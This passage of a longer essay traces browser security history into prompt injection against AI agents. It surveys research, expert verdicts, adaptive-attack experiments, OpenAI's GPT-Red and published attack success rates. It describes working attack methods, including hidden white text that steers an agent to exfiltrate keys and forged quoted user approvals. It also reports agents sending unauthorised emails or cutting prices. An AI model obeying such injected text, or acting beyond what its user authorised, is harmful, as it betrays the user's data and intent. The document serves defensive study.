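In September 2008 Google released Chrome, which split the browser into separate processes, running programs that the operating system keeps apart. One kind, the renderer, reads web pages and runs their scripts. It can't open the user's files and has to ask a more privileged process for anything risky. Chrome's designers assumed that attackers would sometimes take complete control of a renderer, so they had the operating system confine them there. Java's designers had rejected this approach. Dean and colleagues explain that Java used types "instead of separate address spaces" because that made Java faster and easier to build into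 other software. When the type rules failed, an applet could do anything the user could.

Chrome's sandbox protected users' files better than it protected websites from each other. A single renderer process could handle pages from several sites, so an attacker who controlled it could read all of those pages. Google's engineers were already working on site isolation, which gives each website its own process, when researchers disclosed the Spectre flaw in January 2018.

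Spectre is a flaw in processors, and a script could exploit it without any mistake in the browser's code. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. An attack works roughly like this:

1. A script asks for item 1,000 of a list that has only ten items.
2. The processor guesses that the request is valid and reads whatever is at that place in memory, which may be part of a password from another website.
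3. It uses the secret value to choose which other piece of data to load into its cache, a small store of quickly accessible memory.
4. The processor discovers that the request was invalid and discards the result, but the loaded data stays in the cache.
5. The script measures how quickly it can read various pieces of data. The fast one reveals the secret value.

Browser makers first made the clocks available to scripts less precise, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. Google then turned on site isolation for nearly all desktop Chrome users in 2018, although it increased memory use by about 10%. Firefox followed in 2021. With site isolation, browser designers assume a script may be able to read everything in its own process, so they try to keep other websites' data out of that process.

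To take over a computer, an attacker now usually needs at least two flaws, one to control the renderer and another to escape the sandbox. *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes a renderer flaw that let attackers run their own code inside the sandbox through a specially made web page. The sandbox escapes that Google's researchers analysed from 2025 all relied on parts of the operating system or the hardware. In one, Chrome on Windows failed to check a special system value, which let a hijacked renderer insert code into more privileged processes. Other escapes exploited software for the graphics chips in Android phones. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these escapes would have worked against the browser sandbox in general.

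### Flaws exploited before a fix

Google defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days across all kinds of software in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, down sharply from 2021 and 2022. The researchers saw this as a sign that the added protection works, but warned that attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks may have gone undetected.

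The problem continued in 2026. By 10 November, Google had fixed eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*. That is about as many as Charrier and colleagues counted for all browsers in 2025, though the two counts may use different rules.

Far more flaws are repaired before anyone is known to have exploited them. One Chrome update in September fixed 230 flaws, one of which attackers were already exploiting (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*). Another at the start of December fixed 229, of which Google rated 21 critical (Arntz, 2026, *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update*). These updates show that a browser with billions of users still contains serious mistakes after 18 years of work on its sandbox. The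 counts partly reflect how hard people are looking, so they are not evidence that Chrome is becoming less safe.

Each zero-day is potentially a class break, but automatic updates limit how long it stays useful. Attackers also have a reason to save a zero-day for valuable targets, because using it widely makes them more likely to be noticed and lose it. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of 2025's zero-days, across all kinds of software, to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. Most web users are unlikely to be worth such an attack, but a dissident or a journalist may be.

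### Whether the warnings were wrong

The warnings about particular designs have held up well. Dean and colleagues predicted that people would keep finding flaws in Java, and people did until browsers stopped running applets. Hopwood's doubts about ActiveX on the internet also proved right. The Princeton team answered "No" to the question of whether the problem would go away, and that answer is still correct after thirty years.

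The companies also acted on some of the criticism, with the critics' help. *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges* (1996) reports that Wallach and Felten worked on a finer system of permissions for Netscape's next major version. The system would let a game save high scores on the user's disk but not read a bank statement. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, by Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, compares several ways of building such a system.

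Other proposals in the 1996 paper resemble what browsers do now. Dean and colleagues suggested that the browser, rather than the applet, should show the window in which a user chooses a file, and then give the applet access to that file alone. They also wanted an indicator that no applet could fake to show when the camera or microphone was on. Websites today receive files in much the same way, and browsers show when a page is using the camera. The paper credits the idea of the file window to a 1987 article, so browser makers may not have taken it from the paper. Still, the similarity shows that the critics could describe a safer design in 1996.

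Redesign was possible because a stranger's program can be useful without being able to do everything the user can. A game needs the screen and keyboard, and a map briefly needs the user's location. Browser makers could refuse other access and still have a product people wanted. They also accepted incomplete protection. Dean and colleagues thought it would be hard to stop an applet from using up processing power and memory, because legitimate programs may need a lot of both. A web page can still do this, and users usually respond by closing the tab.

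The general advice to browse with JavaScript off did not last, because too many sites stopped working without it and most people who left it on came to no serious harm. A version of the advice survives for people whom governments or surveillance companies may target. Since 2022 Apple has offered them Lockdown Mode, a setting that turns off one of the most frequently attacked parts of the software that runs JavaScript, which makes JavaScript slower.

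## AI agents that read untrusted content: the argument that they cannot be secured

Many security experts think an AI assistant that handles someone's email can't be fully protected, because its language model can't reliably tell the owner's requests from a stranger's. The assistant has to read whatever strangers write, and it also has to search the mailbox and send messages in the owner's name. A browser can refuse a game on a web page almost everything except the screen and keyboard because the game needs little else, but the email assistant needs its access to do its job.

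### One stream of text

A large language model predicts which token (a word or part of a word) should come next in a text. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A model on its own can only produce text, so developers make an agent by connecting the model to an ordinary program that can carry out actions, called tools. The agent then works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a text that contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request.
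2. The model writes either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to fetch unread emails.
3. If the model requested a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the end of the text.
4. The program gives the model the whole text again. The loop repeats until the model writes a reply.

Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise her unread messages. The assistant fetches a reminder from her dentist, a draft from a colleague and a newsletter from a company she has never heard of. The newsletter includes an instruction for any assistant reading it to list the newsletter first. The model's input contains both her request and the company's, written in the same kind of words in a single text. If the model follows both, she gets a summary with the newsletter at the top and has no reason to suspect anything.

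An ordinary email program that works properly can't make this mistake. It acts when she clicks a button and only displays the text of a message, so nothing written in an email can make it send one. The assistant's mistake does little harm here, but it could do a lot if the assistant had more powerful tools. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent summarising an inbox follows instructions in a malicious email and forwards the user's tax documents to an attacker.

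Developers' software adds markers showing whether each part of the text came from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and outsiders normally can't forge them. Developers also train models to treat text from tools as information, not as orders. But the markers don't guarantee that a model will do so, because they only influence its next prediction, along with everything else in the text.

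Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of the markers. They put identical snippets of text inside different markers and trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to recognise from the model's internal activity which marker was present. When they then removed every marker from a conversation, the probe still identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning, because it was written in that style. Labelling the whole conversation as the user's words hardly changed the result. Ye and colleagues compare this to judging a stranger's profession by clothes and speech instead of asking for ID. They also tested 212 variants of a command planted in a web page. The model was more likely to carry out the command when its internal activity more closely matched its response to real user text.

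### From a prank to an attack by strangers

The security company Preamble says it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 (Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*). It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence but obeyed an instruction inside it instead. A day later the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" (Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). Developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, so users could override those instructions. That week, people on Twitter used the trick to make a recruitment company's automated account post absurd statements.

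Willison was amused at first but soon became concerned. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat the other common attacks on web software but had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection. Developers can't test every sentence someone might write, and anyone who can write a sentence can try an attack. A defence that works on one version of a model may also fail on the next.

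In a 2023 talk, Willison said a filter that stops 99% of attacks would get "a failing grade", because attackers keep trying until something works (Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*). If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is lower if the defender notices failed attempts and blocks the attacker, and higher if the attacker learns from those failures.

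In the early cases the attacker was the user, who could usually do no worse than embarrass the developer. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described a more dangerous form, indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions where the victim's assistant is likely to find them, such as in a web page, an email or shared code, and never has to use the assistant directly. The instructions can be made invisible to people. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built with OpenAI's GPT-4.

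They compared an assistant reading a stranger's text to a computer running a stranger's program, the danger browser makers took on in the 1990s. They warned of stolen data, fraud and deliberately misleading summaries. An assistant that both reads and sends email could also pass the attack on to other people's assistants, much as the script on MySpace copied itself from profile to profile in 2005.

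### SQL injection and the telephone whistle

People who debate whether prompt injection can be cured often compare it with two older problems. One is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a name. An attacker types characters that end the name and start a new command, and the database runs it. The Michigan team exploited a similar mistake in the Washington voting server, which ran commands hidden in the names of uploaded files.

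The fix is called a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database can treat that text only as a value for the blank, whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped that companies would offer something similar for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he thought this was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" as the models were then designed.

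David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Executing commands and storing values are different operations in a database, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can highlight which text is data or train the model to prioritise instructions, but they are adding a distinction that the model does not have built in.

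David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused one can do.

The other comparison is with the telephone network. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how AT&T's equipment in the 1960s sent its control signals along the same line as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but callers could still imitate them. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the control signals to a separate channel,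 and whistling into the phone no longer worked. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, has made the same comparison.

Both problems were eventually fixed. An expert in 1970 would have been right to say that no choice of tones could make AT&T's design safe, but wrong to say that no telephone network could be made safe. Schneier expects that someone will eventually separate commands from data in language models too. Even then, the fix might spread slowly. David C notes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after about a decade of break-ins and leaks.

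The comparisons are also imperfect because an agent often needs to act on what it reads, whereas a telephone switch never needs to act on a caller's voice and a database never needs to run a customer's name as a command. Better engineering may not remove this difference. If a man tells his assistant to answer any routine questions from his landlord, the landlord's email should affect what the assistant does. A model that ignored every request in an email would be safer, but it couldn't do this job.

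### The verdicts of 2025 and 2026

The mildest verdict is that no known method secures these agents. A researcher named Bargury demonstrated an attack that hid instructions in a document in tiny white text. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, the hidden text could make it search the victim's Google Drive for secret keys and send them to an outside server. In August 2025 Schneier discussed the attack in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. He wrote that "zero agentic AI systems" were secure against such attacks and that everyone should "stop and really think" before deploying one.

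Others in the field still agreed in 2026. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). This month, Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, said that no vendor "can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

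Several experts also made forecasts. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay, Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because the models cannot mark some tokens as more privileged than others. Each proposed repair gives attackers something new to exploit. If developers put special characters around untrusted text, attackers include the same characters, and if a second model checks the first, attackers can target both. Schneier and Raghavan concluded that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. They were describing current models, so a new design could prove the forecast wrong.

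David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, whose officials had disagreed with Schneier and his colleagues about police access and scanning, so its agreement with Schneier here is more informative than agreement from one of his usual co-signatories would be.

Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. OpenAI had trained a model to attack its browser agent. In one attack the model found, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox makes the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI sells the product, so its admission that the problem will last is persuasive, but its assurance that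 it can keep reducing the risk needs outside evidence.

A few people have gone further and called the problem unsolvable. MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, reported that Ye and colleagues consider it impossible to make language models fully secure. Willison (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took their work as confirmation that models cannot tell privileged text from untrusted text. The experiments by Ye and colleagues support the narrower claim that the models they tested judge where a text came from largely by its style. A model that accurately tracked the markers of a text's source would not have this weakness, and Ye and colleagues describe such tracking as the robust defence.

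Calls not to build or use such agents are rarer. In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told companies to "block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*). These are web browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. Gartner's technical claim was more modest than its advice, since the report's title included the words "for Now" and the ban was to last only until companies could manage the risks. Some of those risks did not involve attackers. For example, employees might have the browser complete their security training for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies.

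Willison said in 2023 that developers would sometimes have to refuse to build an application because it "cannot be safely built" yet. David C wrote that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Both were advising developers to judge each use separately. Someone who wants help sorting newsletters may reasonably accept a risk that a bank would not. The computer scientists who opposed internet voting concluded that nobody should use it because nobody could secure it, and they thought an election needs a guarantee of security. Most critics of agents expect the flaw to persist but don't say that nobody should build them.

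### When a true claim and a false one look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the most careful argument that the problem is permanent. Sahar Abdelnabi, who also worked on the 2023 paper about indirect injection, and Eugene Bagdasarian now think that experts pay too much attention to separating instructions from data. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Such emails are supposed to contain requests, but the agent needs to know whether the department head really approved this one. A defence that stops the agent from relying on anything in the email will block the refund even if the claim is true.

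To analyse such cases, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which the sender may share it. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. They judge an agent's actions by the same factors, and they treat a prompt injection as false information about one of them, such as a forged approval.

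Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts that a message alone does not establish, such as whether a manager has approved a payment.
2. An attacker can write a message that claims whatever would make the action appropriate.
3. In some cases the agent has no evidence that would distinguish the false claim from a true one.
4. If an agent has exactly the same information in two cases, it must treat them alike. If it decides partly at random, it must be equally likely to act in both.
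5. Any rule it follows will therefore let some attacks through or block some honest requests.

To put the last two steps in numbers, let *p* be the probability that the agent acts on the message. It obeys the forged message with probability *p* and refuses the honest one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An agent that acts on only 10% of such messages obeys 10% of the perfect forgeries and refuses 90% of the honest requests.

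An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgement without misrepresenting anyone's authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and that the company may lose the account. Replying quickly serves the user if this is true, but an attacker can invent the same story to exploit the agent's concern for the user's interests.

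The paper first makes the argument informally, then proves the last two steps in an appendix. The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes the third step, that the agent will receive an honest message and a forged one that it can't tell apart. Whether this happens depends on what a particular agent can check, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove this step for every agent.

### The email experiments

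Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were almost identical, but one contained a clause claiming that somebody had already authorised the recipient's assistant to act. The other had a neutral clause, such as one saying that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contained the crude phrases that prompt injection detectors look for. The researchers combined each email with two requests from the user. One asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything, and the other gave it permission to reply.

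They first tested two detectors made by Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen email with a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

These scores are less surprising given that the detectors received only the email, not the user's request, and whether the claim was false depended on what the user had authorised. Meta had also trained them to recognise a different kind of attack. The result shows that a company can't rely on such detectors to catch a plausible lie. A detector that also received the user's request might do better.

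The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. When the user had asked only for a summary, it sent an email in 54.0% of the cases with a false claim of authority and 49.8% of those without one. Most of its mistakes therefore had little to do with the false claims. A version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection did worse, sending an email in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 older attacks written by people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed responses to familiar attack patterns without teaching the model to judge what its user had authorised.

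Their best-known result comes from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They tested an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 150 of the scenarios in which the user had not authorised any email. The original emails had fooled it in one in 150 cases (0.67%). A second copy of the same model then rewrote the emails, using feedback from a judge that saw how the target responded. It had three series of up to 15 attempts at each scenario, and it succeeded in 96.7% of them. Its first email worked 61.4% of the time, so persistence explains only part of the result.

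The most successful emails included a forged earlier message from the user that seemed to give permission. The assistant treated a sender's claim to have the user's approval as only the sender's word, but it treated approval in what looked like a quotation from the user as the user's own instruction. The researchers then sent the best emails unchanged to assistants based on other companies' models. The emails worked 63.3% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 89.3% on its older GPT-5.2 and 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

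The 96.7% figure counts any attack that got the assistant to send an email, even a polite acknowledgement, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could steal the contents of a mailbox. The attacker also knew the assistant's standing instructions. These told the assistant to act on its own and not to ask the user whether to send, so it could not check a claim in the most obvious way.

Other experiments in the paper had no attacker and suggest that some mistakes are avoidable. The researchers gave agents an email thread containing a request they could carry out and a request to contact an outsider, which they had no permission to do. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that messages to outsiders needed approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

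### How far the argument reaches

The argument is weakest where an agent can check what it reads. An email agent could search the user's sent mail for a quoted message, and a company could require managers to approve refunds in a system that outsiders can't write to. The agent could also ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that checks like these can distinguish an honest message from a forgery, in which case their theorem no longer applies, but they argue that each check covers only some claims and an attacker can keep inventing new ones. That is plausible for an agent that can act freely across all of someone's work, but much less so for one that only pays invoices matching an existing order.

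An assistant that asks the user about every email saves little work. People may also approve requests without reading them, which was one of the problems with ActiveX. Security and independence therefore conflict. An agent can give up some independence to stay secure, but one that always acts alone on claims it has no way to check will sometimes be fooled.

The theorem also does not establish how often agents will meet perfect forgeries. If 999 of every 1,000 unverifiable requests are honest, an agent that believes them all makes only one mistake. That may be acceptable if the mistake is a wrongly booked meeting room, but disastrous if it is a bank transfer. Attackers will send more forgeries if they learn that forgeries work.

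The proof applies to people as well as machines. A clerk who gets an email that appears to come from the boss faces the same choice, and criminals steal money from companies this way. Employers still hire clerks, but they tell them to phone the boss before paying, require two signatures for large sums and accept some losses. The theorem alone doesn't show that nobody should deploy an agent, because the same reasoning would rule out hiring a clerk.

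The more specific objection is that language models mix commands with data and can fall for a trick that no clerk would. This is a better reason to trust them less than people, but it may not always apply, since a future design could separate commands from data. Even a model that separated them perfectly could still be fooled by a forged approval, as people can.

People and models also fail in different ways. In an essay summarised by Mark0 in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier compares a language model with a drive-through restaurant worker, who can use instinct, social experience and the employer's training to recognise a scam. A model lacks these layers of context. When a reader of his 2024 essay objected that human assistants can be tricked too, Schneier replied that people have had millennia to learn what kinds of mistakes human assistants make, while AI assistants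 are new and still changing.

Assistants are also more vulnerable than clerks to class breaks, because millions of people can use assistants based on the same model. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the assistant without risking detection, then send the email that worked to everyone who uses it.

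## Training models to resist injected instructions, and the record in use

Developers can also attack private copies of their own models, keep the attacks that work and train the next version to ignore them. This training has made many attacks much less likely to succeed, but it does not guarantee that the model will resist every attack, because it does not separate commands from data inside the model.

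### Training, classifiers and human testers

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, from November 2025, describes how the company protects its Claude models when they work in a web browser. In adversarial training, Anthropic hides malicious instructions in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to obey. Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that scan untrusted content for signs of an attack before the model acts on it. Its own security researchers look for attacks that both measures miss.

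These defenses can make an agent less useful. A model may learn to abandon its task whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also the user's work. Classifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 hides an attack and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It will flag about 100 harmless emails for every attack, and a user who sees that many warnings will stop reading them.

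Some newer products also check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's "auto mode" scans incoming text and uses a second classifier to block dangerous actions, such as sending a file to a stranger, so an attack must get past both the scan and the classifier.

### Twelve defences that failed

Until late 2025, researchers mostly tested defences on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each defence. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

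The twelve included the main approaches then in use. Some put warnings or markers around untrusted text, some retrained the model and some filtered its input with a classifier. One was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and which Microsoft uses alongside other protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The study showed that a success rate near zero means little if the attackers had no chance to adapt, and Anthropic now cites it as a reason not to rely on fixed tests. It does not prove that every defence must fail. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested the defences one at a time, whereas companies combine several. Their attackers could also experiment freely, but a criminal might lose an account after a few failures.

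### GPT-Red

Developers can also use an adaptive attacker during training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. The training worked like this:

1. GPT-Red receives a scenario in which it controls part of what a defending model will read, such as an email or a banner on a web page.
2. It writes an injection, sees how the defender responds and tries again.
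3. OpenAI's training program rewards GPT-Red if the attack succeeds. It rewards the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red can earn rewards only by finding stronger or different attacks.

The defender must finish the task because otherwise it could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training its next model, GPT-5.6.

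GPT-Red found a successful attack on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

GPT-Red also beat an agent in real use that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, but a well-funded attacker could train something similar.

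The training appears to have helped. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that reached a success rate of 95% or more on GPT-5.1. The same class worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ability and no increase in refusals of honest requests. But OpenAI had trained Sol on attacks written by GPT-Red, so these results are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a different attacker.

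In a small academic experiment, training a model on a larger collection of attacks left it less resistant to an unfamiliar one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attackers against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful of these hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

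Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection also gave worse results in two of the researchers' three other comparisons. They think the attackers kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies of the same attacks. They then built a system that rewards an attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks worked on the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots.

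### What the published rates measure

Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its browser agents since August 2025:

| Model and date | Test | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First browser agent, August 2025 | 123 prepared test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
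| Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.7% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of attempts or test cases. The 2026 rows are for models that write out their reasoning before acting. Anthropic had switched to a harder test with attacks by professional testers before the rate rose from 8.0% to 31.5%, so the rise does not mean that Claude got worse. VentureBeat reports that 50.7% of attempts on the new test succeeded against an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6. On the same test, the rate without safeguards fell by a factor of more than eight from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

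Anthropic reports that the older safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, refers to the zero in the last row, which the article explains applies only with auto mode on. Without safeguards, at least one attack worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but does not say whether the attackers could adjust their attacks to auto mode. A sample of 129 scenarios can also miss uncommon weaknesses. If an attack works in one scenario in 100, a random sample of 129 will include none of those scenarios about 27% of the time.

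One model may resist attacks better than another in one setting but worse in a different setting. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.93% of attempts, a lower rate than against Opus 5. But when the models controlled a whole computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 2.25% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.54% of the time against Opus 5. Greater ability does not guarantee resistance either. The browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

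A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan allows some comparison between companies' models. Gray Swan held a competition to find attacks on leading models, and the benchmark uses 1,130 of those attacks that worked well across different models. Competitors could adapt their attacks, but Anthropic later tested Opus 5 with fixed versions. The benchmark's 28 scenarios involve coding, using a computer and working with other tools. Without safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the chance within 15 attempts was 5.5%.

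Other companies' models did worse. The best was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3.1% on one attempt, roughly in line with OpenAI's report that the model resisted more than 97% of attacks in several of its own tests of indirect injection. Within 15 attempts Sol's rate was 20.0%, barely below the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This suggests that the latest round of training did little to protect the model from other people's attacks. It does not show that the method has no effect, because OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the competition, so its score is not directly comparable.

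Anthropic ran these tests itself, which is a reason to be cautious about the comparison with its competitors. But OpenAI had published less for others to examine. For GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found only one score for resisting known attacks that arrive through connected services, 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

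Later Claude models have maintained the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Its summary also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. As an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Those requests come from the user rather than from injected text, so a model can get better at resisting injection while becoming more willing to help a malicious user.

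Fable 5 had a rate of 2.8% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. It is a predecessor of Anthropic's current flagship, Fable 5.2. Cheaper models matter too, because companies use them for large volumes of routine work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported an improvement in Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive tasks.

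### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 3.0% in 15 attempts and about 86% in 1,000. Gray Swan's benchmark gave a lower figure for 15 attempts, 2.0%.

Attempts are independent if knowing that one failed doesn't change the odds of the next succeeding. In practice, some tasks are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so an attacker who has already failed 14 times is probably facing a hard one. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 controlling a computer is an extreme example. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15 times. All the successes came in one scenario, whereas attackers would have succeeded at least once in about nine if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

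The same pattern appeared with Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

The assumption of independence can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from simple repetition, but 63% is still very high. According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 attackers who had 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 on a computer screen succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Attackers can also concentrate on a task once they know it is vulnerable. In the one scenario where Opus 5 failed, about one attempt in 13 worked.

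An attacker can also try many people once each. If one message to each of a million users has an average success rate of 0.2%, the expected number of victims is 2,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the actual number could be far from 2,000, because many of those users have the same model, and a given message may work on nearly all of them or on nearly none.

### Attacks on real products

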